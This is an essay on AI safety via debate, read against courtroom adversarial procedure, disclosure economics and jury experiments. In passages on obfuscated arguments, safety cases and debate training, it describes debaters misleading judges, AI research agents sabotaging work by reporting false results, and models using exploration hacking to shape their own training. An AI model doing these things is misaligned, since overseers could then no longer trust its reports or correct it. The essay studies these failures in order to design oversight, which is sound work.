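# Courtroom adversarial procedure as a model for honesty safeguards in AI debate

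## How trials and AI debates use opposed advocates

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which made the better case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems to give honest answers. They considered legal argument a useful analogy because lawyers and experts regularly explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them. They suggested that designers of debates should learn when such argument reaches the truth and when it fails.

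Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and England have long relied on partisan advocates, whose conduct they restrict with rules. The first proposals for AI debate had very few rules. Which of the courtroom's rules are worth copying depends on what each one does in a trial, so this section describes trials first.

### The order of a trial

In the US federal courts, for example, a civil case begins when the plaintiff, who wants a remedy, files a complaint describing the injury and how the defendant caused it. The defendant then files an answer, generally within 21 days. These documents are called the pleadings. Disclosure, which American lawyers call "discovery", comes next. According to the U.S. Courts' public guide *Civil Cases*, each side must give the other information such as witnesses' identities and copies of documents, and lawyers may question witnesses under oath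 before trial. The U.S. Courts tell journalists that the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a settlement or a judge's order.

At trial, each lawyer may open by outlining what the evidence will prove. The plaintiff's lawyer then calls and questions witnesses, and the defendant's lawyer cross-examines them, looking for error, ambiguity or inconsistency. The defendant's witnesses follow. Either lawyer may object to a question as irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial, and if the judge agrees, the witness does not answer. Closing arguments come after the evidence. The fact-finder, either a jury or a judge, then decides what happened. A civil plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal jury may convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

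In adversarial procedure, each party's advocate gathers and presents that party's case, and a neutral person or panel decides. In inquisitorial procedure, the continental European tradition, an official charged with finding the truth directs the gathering and presentation of evidence, and the parties do less. Findley (2012), in *Adversarial Inquisitions*, describes the dispute between defenders of the two systems. One camp holds that only testing by a motivated opponent explores the facts fully. The other holds that a process aimed at the truth will find it more reliably than a process aimed at winning.

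### The debate game

An AI debate keeps a trial's two partisans and neutral judge but drops most of its other features. In the simplest version, two agents receive the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps under the instruction to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each trains to maximise its own chance of winning. The opponent is usually a copy of the same model, which makes the training a form of self-play. After training, the agents can simply state their answers without holding the debate.

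Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows one line of argument down to a statement simple enough for the judge to assess, so neither debater has to list every point for and against Bali.

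A mathematical example shows why debate might be powerful. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and Bob thinks she is lying. She must give a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is also false, and Bob says which. They keep dividing the disputed part in the same way until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of a trillion numbers takes about forty steps. In complexity theory, a judge who can only check one adviser's solution can settle the problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

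Because real debaters are imperfect and real judges are human, the method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The intuition is that a lie has to be consistent with everything else the opponent can point to. In one of their thought experiments, two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. One truthfully says that a certain spot is a cat's green eye, and the other insists it is a blade of grass. The first replies that grass would also leave green above or below the spot, so the second has to lie again to defend the original claim.

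Irving and colleagues treated the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical one that could be true in some settings and false in others. They worried, for instance, about judges who start out believing the falsehood and discount whatever the other side says. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a different problem in 2020, when they ran debates between people about physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters could build an obfuscated argument, a long one containing an error that neither debater can locate, and such an argument takes less effort to make than to refute. Theorists have since tried to fix this with new debate protocols, which are rules for who speaks when, what evidence the debaters may show, who judges and how the debaters earn their reward. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees, but only for "sufficiently stable"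 problems, roughly those where tiny errors in the intermediate steps don't change the answer. For other problems, whether the claim holds still depends on the question and the judge.

In the original game, agents choose what to argue, but lawyers mostly do not, and neither do the debaters in many experiments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned one debater the correct answer to a question about a short story and the other an incorrect one, so that they could measure how often judges found the truth. The terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" refer only to the assigned side, so an honest debater can still say false things. The debaters had read the story but the judge had not, which is called information asymmetry. In each turn of up to 750 characters, a debater could include 250 characters of verified quotes, which the software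 marked as word-for-word genuine.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. In their tests, that answer was wrong half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, where one system tries to satisfy a person who cannot check its work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday use has the same structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. When people played the debaters and advisers, judges did better in debate than in consultancy.

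### Arguing for a conclusion and stating a fact

Assigning sides means one debater has to argue for something false, which seems at odds with honesty. Lawyers have long faced this problem, and their regulators address it by distinguishing the conclusion an advocate argues for from the facts the advocate presents as true.

The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Candor toward the tribunal*, which follows the American Bar Association's model rule, sets out typical duties for lawyers. A lawyer must present the client's case persuasively and need not vouch for the evidence or give an impartial account of the law. But the lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law or offer evidence they know is false, and must correct an important false statement made earlier. A lawyer who only suspects that evidence is false may still use it, but may not ignore an obvious falsehood.

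The Bar Standards Board's *Code of Conduct*, which binds barristers in England and Wales, covers the case of a client who privately confesses to the crime and then pleads not guilty. The barrister may not reveal the confession without the client's consent. The barrister may test the reliability of the prosecution's witnesses and then tell the jury, "The prosecution has not made you sure that my client is guilty," but may not say, "My client did not do it," blame someone else, or put forward an alibi.

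Both sentences are arguments for the same verdict. The permitted one makes a claim about the strength of the evidence, which the jurors heard and can judge for themselves, while the forbidden one makes a claim about the world that the speaker knows is untrue. Honesty safeguards in court restrict such false statements but still let advocates argue for the conclusion they were assigned. A debate protocol could do the same by letting the dishonest debater argue for its answer while checking what it says about the source and penalising false statements.

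A defence barrister can win just by pointing out gaps in the prosecution's case, because the defendant wins if the jury is left in doubt. In a typical AI debate, neither side has the burden of proof, and the judge picks the likelier of two answers. A dishonest debater who only points out gaps will therefore often lose to an opponent with a positive case, and so is more tempted to invent one.

A ban on false statements also doesn't stop a debater from misleading people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters accuse different suspects in detective stories. The debaters could reinterpret the evidence but were instructed not to fabricate facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to add padding, jargon, logical fallacies or an early anchoring claim. Among 369 human judges, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points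 towards the manipulated side, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only manipulations that already swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary one would presumably have less effect. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, reach a related theoretical result. A debater can shade each claim too slightly to endanger its chance of winning, yet the amount this conveys about a matter the judge never had to decide can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

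### What critics of the courts object to

In his lecture *The Search for Truth*, Frankel (1975), a federal trial judge, described the advocate's business as winning, "if possible without violating the law", and complained that the ethical rules impose no positive obligation to the truth. He observed that the methods that expose a lying witness also make an honest one look unreliable.

Michael and colleagues addressed such criticisms. They accepted the usual case for zealous advocates, that each side will bring out evidence the other would leave out. They had seen what can happen without an opposing advocate in their own consultancies, where in about half of the mistaken verdicts the judge had failed to extract key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. They then listed objections from Frankel, Findley and Jerome Frank, a judge who attacked the American trial in the 1930s and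 1940s.

Two of the objections concern inequality. Frankel argues that a more skilled advocate with a larger stock of tricks may beat the better case. Findley argues that the two sides have unequal resources. In American criminal cases the prosecution has the police, the forensic laboratories and the crime scene, and he cites a study in which court-appointed defence lawyers in New York had investigated only 27% of their homicide cases. Michael and colleagues reply that in AI debate the same model can argue both sides. This is a good reply about resources, and it resembles Findley's own proposal for an office whose lawyers would alternate between prosecuting and defending. It is a weaker reply about skill, because a model may be better at inventing a plausible story than at refuting one, and giving the opponent a copy of the model doesn't correct that imbalance.

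Findley also objects to "trial by ambush". Each side in a criminal case can keep much of its evidence secret and surprise the other side with it at the last moment. Michael and colleagues suggest that using one model for both debaters would also even out access to information. Ambush was hard in their experiment because both debaters had read the whole story and the judge could always ask for another round. Still, a debater who knows about a damaging passage has no duty to show it to the judge.

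Frankel thought the adversarial trial so laborious that the system survives only because most people entitled to a trial negotiate a guilty plea instead. Michael and colleagues point out that machines can argue at length for very little money. A human judge's time is still expensive, however, and their study took points off the judge's score for every extra round.

Frank raises the last objection, that partisans distort the facts themselves, above all in how they handle witnesses. Findley adds research in which lying witnesses became more believable with repeated interviews. Michael and colleagues offer no remedy for this problem. They call it an open question whether, and in which cases, weighing two opposing versions of the facts leads to the truth.

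One argument against using the inquisitorial magistrate as the model instead is that an AI magistrate would need an incentive to seek the truth, and supplying that incentive is the problem debate is supposed to solve. This seems right about a single AI investigator whom everyone simply trusts, but it is a weaker argument against designs that fall between the magistrate and opposed advocates. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, replaces adversarial persuasion with a collaborative procedure that reduces a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

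### Where the analogy gives way

Courts serve aims besides truth. American judges exclude reliable evidence when the police violated someone's privacy to get it, and the Constitution protects people from a second trial for the same offence. Frankel accepted that courts acquit many guilty people in order to convict few innocent ones. Freedman, in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, defends adversarial procedure partly for the sake of individual dignity. An AI debater has no client with a claim to these protections. A designer can therefore ignore rules that serve only these other aims, and should be slow to assume that a rule helps fact-finders just because courts have kept it.

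Trials also separate witnesses from advocates. Witnesses swear to tell the truth, while what the lawyers say in their opening statements "is not evidence", as the Arizona Courts' *Civil Trial Process* puts it. An AI debater fills both roles, telling the judge in a single paragraph what the source contains and what follows from it. Unless a verified quote supports the claims about the source, the judge has to work out which sentences report facts and which argue for a conclusion, so the distinction is much harder to enforce than in a courtroom.

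Finally, courts and regulators can punish a lie separately from the verdict, through perjury charges or professional discipline, even when the liar's side wins. In the basic debate game, the reward depends only on winning, so a debater is not penalized for a lie that the judge misses. When debate is used to produce reward labels for stronger models, as studied in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), each verdict helps shape a model's later behavior, so training may even reinforce the lie. A jury's mistake mainly affects the parties to one case, but if a debate judge keeps making the same mistake, debaters can learn to exploit it.

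The courtroom safeguards to compare with AI debate are authentication of evidence, exclusion rules, disclosure duties, cross-examination, sanctions, professional reputation, and the choice and training of the judge.

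## Checking whether a question suits opposed advocates

Two opposed advocates can help a judge find the truth on some questions and obscure it on others. Economists have studied when each happens using models in which interested parties show evidence to a judge, and computer scientists have used models of AI debate. Both groups have proved that competition reveals the truth under certain assumptions, and a designer can check whether those assumptions fit a given question.

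### When silence gives a party away

Suppose a court must set damages between $0 and $100, with every figure equally likely at the outset. The plaintiff holds a document proving a loss of $70. She can produce it or withhold it, but she can't forge a different one.

If the judge awarded the average of $50 to plaintiffs who stayed silent, every plaintiff with proof of more than $50 would produce it. Only those with proof of less would stay silent, so the judge should cut the award for silence to $25. Plaintiffs with proof of between $25 and $50 would then come forward, and the award for silence would keep falling until it reached zero. Economists call this process "unravelling". A sceptical judge who foresees it assumes from the start that a silent plaintiff lost nothing, so the plaintiff produces her proof of $70. If the defendant held the document instead, the judge would treat his silence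 as an admission that the loss was $100, so the defendant would produce it too.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) concluded that one party is enough if the judge thinks strategically and knows both what evidence might exist and what the party wants.

A naive judge learns only from the evidence shown and otherwise awards $50. If a document proves a $70 loss and only the defendant has it, he withholds it and saves $20. If the plaintiff also has a copy, she produces it. Had the document proved a $30 loss, the defendant would have produced it. When both parties have the document, one of them gains by showing it unless the figure is exactly $50, so the judge learns the truth without inferring anything from silence. This works because the parties' interests are directly opposed. A plaintiff and her creditor, who both want high damages, would both hide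 proof of a $30 loss. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally sufficient when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

Unravelling also stops if the party might have nothing to show. If there is an even chance that the plaintiff has no document, silence doesn't necessarily mean that the plaintiff is hiding one, and the judge's best estimate after silence settles at about $41. A plaintiff with proof of $70 still produces it, but one with proof of $30 stays silent and gains about $11. If the chance of having no document is only one in ten, the estimate falls to about $24.

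*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who hold different pieces of evidence and may have to pay to show them. A party pays only when silence would leave the judge's belief well short of what its evidence supports. If another party is also likely to speak, that party's evidence will on average move the judge towards the truth anyway, so the first party has less reason to pay. Adding a second party can therefore leave the judge worse informed, even when the two have opposing interests. When hiding evidence costs money instead, as it does under legal duties to disclose, the effect reverses and each party's openness encourages the other's.

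When a debate protocol limits quotation, each passage a debater discloses leaves less room for others. This may do little harm when both debaters have read the same short story, but it's a greater worry when each has searched a different part of a large archive.

### Paying for the search

So far we have assumed that the parties already have their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to motivate people to look for evidence. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate their model as a choice between policy A, an opposite policy B and the status quo. There may be a good reason for A, a good reason for B, both or neither. Two opposite reasons cancel out, so the decision-maker changes policy only if exactly one is found. Nobody can verify how hard an investigator searched, or write a contract on what the search found, so pay can depend only on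 the decision.

Suppose each advocate's search takes $300 worth of effort and has a one-in-four chance of finding a reason for her side. An advocate for A who is paid only if the decision is A earns her bonus when she finds a reason and her opponent doesn't, which happens 3 times in 16. A $1,600 bonus therefore just covers her effort on average, and two advocates cost an average of $600.

Now suppose one neutral investigator earns a $1,600 bonus for a decision either way. Searching for both reasons earns the bonus 6 times in 16, for an average of $600, but takes $600 worth of effort. Searching for only one earns it 4 times in 16, for an average of $400, and takes $300 worth of effort. The investigator therefore skips the second search, because a second discovery could only cancel the first. A $2,400 bonus would make both searches worthwhile, but would raise the average payment to $900. If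 each search had at least an even chance of success, no bonus would make the second search worthwhile.

The reward in AI training shapes what a model learns to do rather than compensating it for its time, so training differs somewhat from paying for effort. But the problem of discoveries cancelling each other out still applies. A single adviser rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer gains nothing by finding the best objection to that answer, while an opposing debater benefits from finding it.

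The argument for opposed advocates is strongest when the designer can base rewards only on the verdict. If software can check the evidence, the designer has other ways to reward a thorough search. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that also depend on the information provided, and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

Timing can also weaken an advocate's incentive to search. Once the advocate for A has found a reason, the advocate for B can hope only for the status quo, and Beniers and colleagues show that she will stop searching unless she is also rewarded for that outcome. They suggest letting the advocates search in turn and setting the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found. In a debate, basing each side's reward on the judge's stated probability, and not just on who wins, might similarly keep a losing debater looking for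 evidence.

### What it means when neither side has proof

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two opposed parties. The adversarial procedure does strictly better, even when the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because an arbitrator who hears both sides can allocate the burden of proof and so learn from contests that look inconclusive.

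Suppose a builder claims payment for a job. If he did the work, there is an 80% chance that he has a signed receipt. If he didn't, there is only a 30% chance that the customer can prove it. Neither side produces any evidence. This would happen 20% of the time if the builder did the work and 70% of the time if he didn't, so an arbitrator who started at even odds should now put the chance that he did it at 22% and rule against him.

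The calculation requires the arbitrator to know how likely each side was to have proof. In AI debate, copies of one model with the same access to the source may be equally likely to have it, in which case the judge learns nothing when neither offers any. On some questions, though, one answer is easier to prove with a quote. If the debaters disagree about whether a character in a story mentions a brother, a single sentence could show that she does, but no single sentence could show that she never does. The judge should therefore count a missing quote against the debater who says she does.

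Other models are less favourable to advocates. In Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000), the adversarial court compares only the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while a neutral inquisitor averages a sample. The parties know more, but the inquisitor is unbiased, and neither system is always better. An average seems the better guide when outliers are common, as in a large, noisy scientific literature where either side can find one striking study. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial trials deliver a given level of justice at lower social cost, but that the parties' wealth limits what they spend on investigation. Kartik and colleagues say that their result on costly disclosure qualifies Shin's case for adversarial procedure.

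### How far a simple judge can reach

In these economic models, the judge can understand any document a party produces, but AI debate is meant for cases where the whole argument is too long for the judge to read.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With a single adviser, the answer to question q is yes if there is some message x for which H(q, x) accepts. If an opponent may reply, the answer is yes when there is some x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a chain with polynomially many turns.

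The prime-counting game illustrates the chain with small numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven.

1. She splits the range and claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half, which really has two.
2. She claims two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the first of these, which has only one.
3. She claims one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12. Bob disputes the first.
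4. She claims that 9 is prime and 10 is not. Bob disputes 9, and the judge finds that it is 3 times 3.

If Alice had truthfully said six and counted each part correctly, Bob could have disputed any part and still lost.

The judge can decide a debate after reading very little of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect. For a calculation that a circuit of s logic gates can perform, log(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 for a million gates.

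All this assumes that Bob knows which half of Alice's count is false. He can count for himself when the range goes up to 16, but he may have no feasible way to do so when the range is astronomically large. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power.

### Errors that neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument exploits the limits of what the opposing debater can compute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a huge number made by multiplying two random primes. A fast test shows both debaters, Alice and Bob, that the number is not prime. Alice claims that it is prime anyway, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient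 way to do that for numbers of this kind. He has to guess a range, so he will probably be wrong and lose the debate.

The trick looks suspicious here, but it often didn't in the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran. The judge saw a long argument in which almost any step held up when checked. One debater said there was probably no mistake, and the other said there probably was. Long honest arguments looked much the same. An earlier remedy, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the complete argument, which loses the advantage of following a single branch.

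In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true, instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge what is left. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to Bob's error.

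If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an error she can't locate.

To let an honest Alice beat a Bob who doubts everything, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. Then ρ is 4. If Bob's estimate for the conclusion is 40 percentage points too low, he must be wrong by at least 10 points about some study, and Alice can pursue that error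 until it reaches the human judge. Rewards grow each round, so catching him at the end outweighs her earlier losses. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, ρ is 50, and Bob can defeat it by lowering his estimate for each study by two points.

The guarantee for honest provers also requires Alice to be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Bob's guarantee against a dishonest Alice needs neither assumption, but it holds only on average over many questions, and his computation grows steeply with the number of subclaims. One factor in the bound is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The first version of the proof defined stability with the wrong kind of probability, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects it.

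In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states which subclaims are true. If her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in those subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one at random, with weights computed from the structure of her argument, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In the example with two-thirds support, at least a quarter of the studies Alice cites must be bad if her conclusion is false, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a bad one. Over three rounds, his chance of catching her is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the three-round debate about 190 times raises it to 95%. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 statements.

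Honesty is now each debater's best policy on every question, whatever the other does. The same work proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. So if every available argument for an answer is fragile, cleverer rules of this kind won't help.

### From a theorem to a safety argument

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, asked what else a developer would have to show before relying on such results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to show that

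- training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game,
- an agent playing that well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases,
- continued debate training keeps the error rate low after deployment, and
- the setting can tolerate that many errors.

A good protocol supports only the second claim, and only if the human judgements at the bottom of the debate are reliable. The first claim could fail through "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues had ideas for detecting this but no robust method. To support the last claim, they proposed running the agent in an offline datacentre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and then resetting it. They also excluded questions that depend on value judgements. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case along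 these lines.

### Conditions the two theories share

Both theories need some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. The economists assume documents nobody can forge, and Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. A question about the contents of a contract meets this requirement, while a question about what will happen in ten years mostly doesn't, although parts of the argument may rest on records the judge can inspect.

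An honest debater must also be able to get the decisive evidence. In court this means having the relevant document, and in AI debate it means being able to answer the subquestions. Before running any debates, a designer can test this by asking the model the subquestions separately, on problems with known answers. The judge needs a similar test on the small questions where debates end.

The debaters' interests have to be opposed in practice as well as on paper. The rules can oppose them by rewarding one side when the other loses, but if two copies of a model both avoid a line of argument, they are like the plaintiff and creditor who would both hide the low figure.

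Finally, a debate needs a rule for which side loses when doubt remains. Shin's arbitrator chooses that side, while prover-estimator debate puts the burden on the prover, so a correct but fragile argument fails along with the false ones. That is reasonable when accepting a falsehood would be worse than getting no answer. To estimate in advance how often correct arguments would fail, a designer can take typical ones and ask how many of their supporting claims would have to be wrong before the conclusion changed. A review of many independent studies may survive several mistakes, but a proof with a hundred essential steps fails if any step is wrong, so a formal proof checker suits it better than a debate.

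## Experiments on adversarial presentation with human decision-makers

Economic models of disclosure assume a judge who either reasons perfectly or takes evidence at face value. Real people fall in between, and since the early 1970s psychologists, lawyers and economists have run experiments on how they decide after hearing opposed advocates. The experiments measure three outcomes, and a procedure can do well on one and badly on another. Bias is how far an expectation formed before the hearing changes the verdict. Accuracy is how often people get the facts right, which researchers can measure only if they know the truth. Perceived fairness is whether people think the procedure was proper.

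### Resisting an expectation of guilt

In 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind ran the best-known experiment. College students had to decide whether a man who reacted violently to an assault in a tavern had lawfully defended himself. They heard 50 short factual statements, 25 suggesting that he had and 25 that he had not. Beforehand, the researchers read half of the students a series of cases in which such violence was mostly unlawful, so these students expected guilt.

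Some students heard one person read all fifty statements, a format meant to represent inquisitorial procedure. Others heard a "prosecution" student read the 25 damaging statements and a "defense" student read the rest. Among students with no induced expectation, verdicts did not differ significantly between the two formats. Among those who expected guilt, significantly more convicted after hearing the single presenter. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging statements.

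In *Book Review*, a 1977 assessment of the whole research programme, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners expect an advocate to be partisan and discount what he says, but assume a lone presenter is balanced and so listen less critically. If they are right, a debate judge should always know that the debaters are arguing for assigned sides.

The 1972 experiment also found that whichever side spoke last had more influence. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, lists later studies with the same result. In one, the last item heard carried extra weight only if people revised their judgement after every item. A debate judge who reports a new probability after each round does this too, so it would be sensible to vary which debater speaks last. Engel still cites only the 1972 experiment for the main finding, that opposed presentation reduces bias.

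Three years after the experiment, the law professor Damaska accepted its findings but disputed their interpretation in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. He argued that the students took fifty statements as true and applied a legal standard to them without weighing any evidence. Their task was closer to hearing closing arguments than to hearing witnesses. There was also no correct verdict, so the students who followed their expectation may have been right. Because the facts were split 25 to 25, a slight influence in either direction could decide the case.

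Damaska's main objection was that the students sat and listened in the inquisitorial version, just as they did in the adversarial one. A continental judge questions the witnesses, and Damaska thought this was the whole point of the system. Diamond and Zeisel agree that the researchers compared extremes. They note that in real continental courts, opposing lawyers suggest most of the evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished.

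Damaska concluded that the experiment supported a narrower claim, that in close cases two opposed summaries of established facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one summary does. This result is modest for courts but more useful for AI debate, where a largely passive judge reads two opposed summaries. However, a debater's statements may be false, a possibility the students never had to consider.

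He also proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, list every fact a viewer could observe, and show the film to witnesses. Some judges would then question the witnesses, while others would listen to opposing lawyers question them. Comparing each judge's findings with the film would measure accuracy directly.

### Hearing only one side

A judge in consultancy never hears an opposing advocate. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, studied how well people allow for the side they haven't heard. In their first experiment, 137 students read about six legal disputes and guessed how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments, had voted for the plaintiff. Some students also read both sides' arguments, while others read only background information, or background plus one side's arguments. The instructions reminded these other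 students each time that the jurors knew more. The arguments added no new facts, so a careful reader could have predicted most of what the missing side would say.

Students still leaned towards the side they had read. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, those who read only the defendant's guessed 9.5, and those who read both guessed 11.3. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver speeches of about four minutes, and the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to almost five votes. One-sided audiences were also slightly more confident, giving narrower ranges for the likely vote. The bias was greatest when the two sides' arguments were equally persuasive.

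Hearing both sides had less effect on accuracy. In the first experiment, students who read both sides missed the true share of votes by 18 percentage points on average, as did those who read only the defendant's side. Those who read only the plaintiff's side missed by 22 points. In the experiment with actors, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

In the last experiment, a simple question about the other side's arguments removed most of the bias. The 149 students read one side of two cases, and half of them rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger before guessing the votes. The gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only guesses was 7.1 votes without the rating and 2.7 with it. On average, students expected the unseen arguments to be almost as strong as the ones they had read, so the bias seems to come more from forgetting about the other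 side than from underrating it.

A second debater may therefore help partly by reminding the judge that another side exists. Researchers could measure this effect by asking consultancy judges the same rating question before they decide. If that closed much of the gap between consultancy and debate, it would provide much of the benefit of a second debater with far less computation.

### How a weak case changes the evidence

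Defenders of adversarial procedure say that partisans search harder and so bring out more facts. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, with 104 first-year law students acting as lawyers in a self-defence case. The students had five chances to buy facts, at a higher price in points each time, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. The researchers told half of them to win for a client, with pay that depended partly on the verdict, and the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also varied the share of favourable facts a student found (25%, 50% or 75%).

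Partisans searched harder only when they were losing. If just a quarter of the facts helped their client, they bought 26 on average, compared with about 20 for students serving the court. With balanced or favourable facts, there was no reliable difference. Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while students serving the court passed on nearly the same mix they had found. The number of different facts that reached the judge was about the same under every arrangement, between 18 and 20, but the mix changed:

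| Who the two lawyers served | Share of facts found for and against the first lawyer's side | Share presented to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both served the court | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| First served a client, second served the court | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| | 75–25 | 88–12 |
| Both served clients | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| | 25–75 | about 36–64 |

The purchases roughly explain the last row. When both lawyers were partisans, the one with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favourable. The one with the strong case bought only 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each lawyer reports only the favourable facts, the judge hears about 7 for the weak case and 13 for the strong one, a split of about 35 to 65.

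Lind and colleagues saw an advantage in the losing side's extra search, which partly corrects the sample if the lawyers' first finds are lopsided by bad luck. But if the lopsided mix is accurate, the extra search makes the case look closer than it is. Equal limits on quotation can make this worse in AI debate. If both debaters use their full allowance, the judge sees equal amounts of evidence for each answer, even if the source overwhelmingly supports one of them. The judge then has to rely on the strength of the quotes, because their number is uninformative.

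The experiment stopped before anyone reached a verdict, and the researchers formed the pairs afterwards from students who had often worked without a real opponent. Diamond and Zeisel add that a practising lawyer has many cases and may settle a weak one to spend time on another. An AI debater argues one question at a time and can't settle, so the students' situation may resemble a debater's more than a lawyer's.

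Students acting as partisan lawyers gave less one-sided presentations when they expected a partisan opponent (about 0.85, where 1 is completely one-sided) than when they thought the other lawyer was serving the court (about 0.95). Lind and colleagues suspected that highly motivated students had mistaken some damaging facts for helpful ones. Diamond and Zeisel think the students may have admitted damaging facts because the opponent would raise them anyway, as defence lawyers often do with a client's criminal record. If Diamond and Zeisel are right, expecting a reply makes advocates somewhat more candid.

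### Witnesses and experts who drift towards a side

In the experiments described so far, the facts were fixed and the advocates only chose which ones to present. Damaska warned that partisans also alter testimony. A witness preparing with a lawyer may fill gaps in memory with whatever suits the lawyer's case, and later mistake the additions for real memories.

Sheppard and Vidmar tested whether a partisan lawyer's interview changes a witness's testimony in two studies published in 1980. Psychology undergraduates, 52 in the first study and 51 in the second, watched a film of a fight. Another student, playing either a partisan or a non-partisan lawyer, then interviewed each witness, and the witnesses testified a week after watching the film. In both studies, partisan interviewers shifted testimony in their client's favour, and the shift influenced people who judged the case from the testimony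 alone. The effect depended on the interviewer's personality, and partisans who scored low on a measure of manipulativeness often got testimony that hurt their own client.

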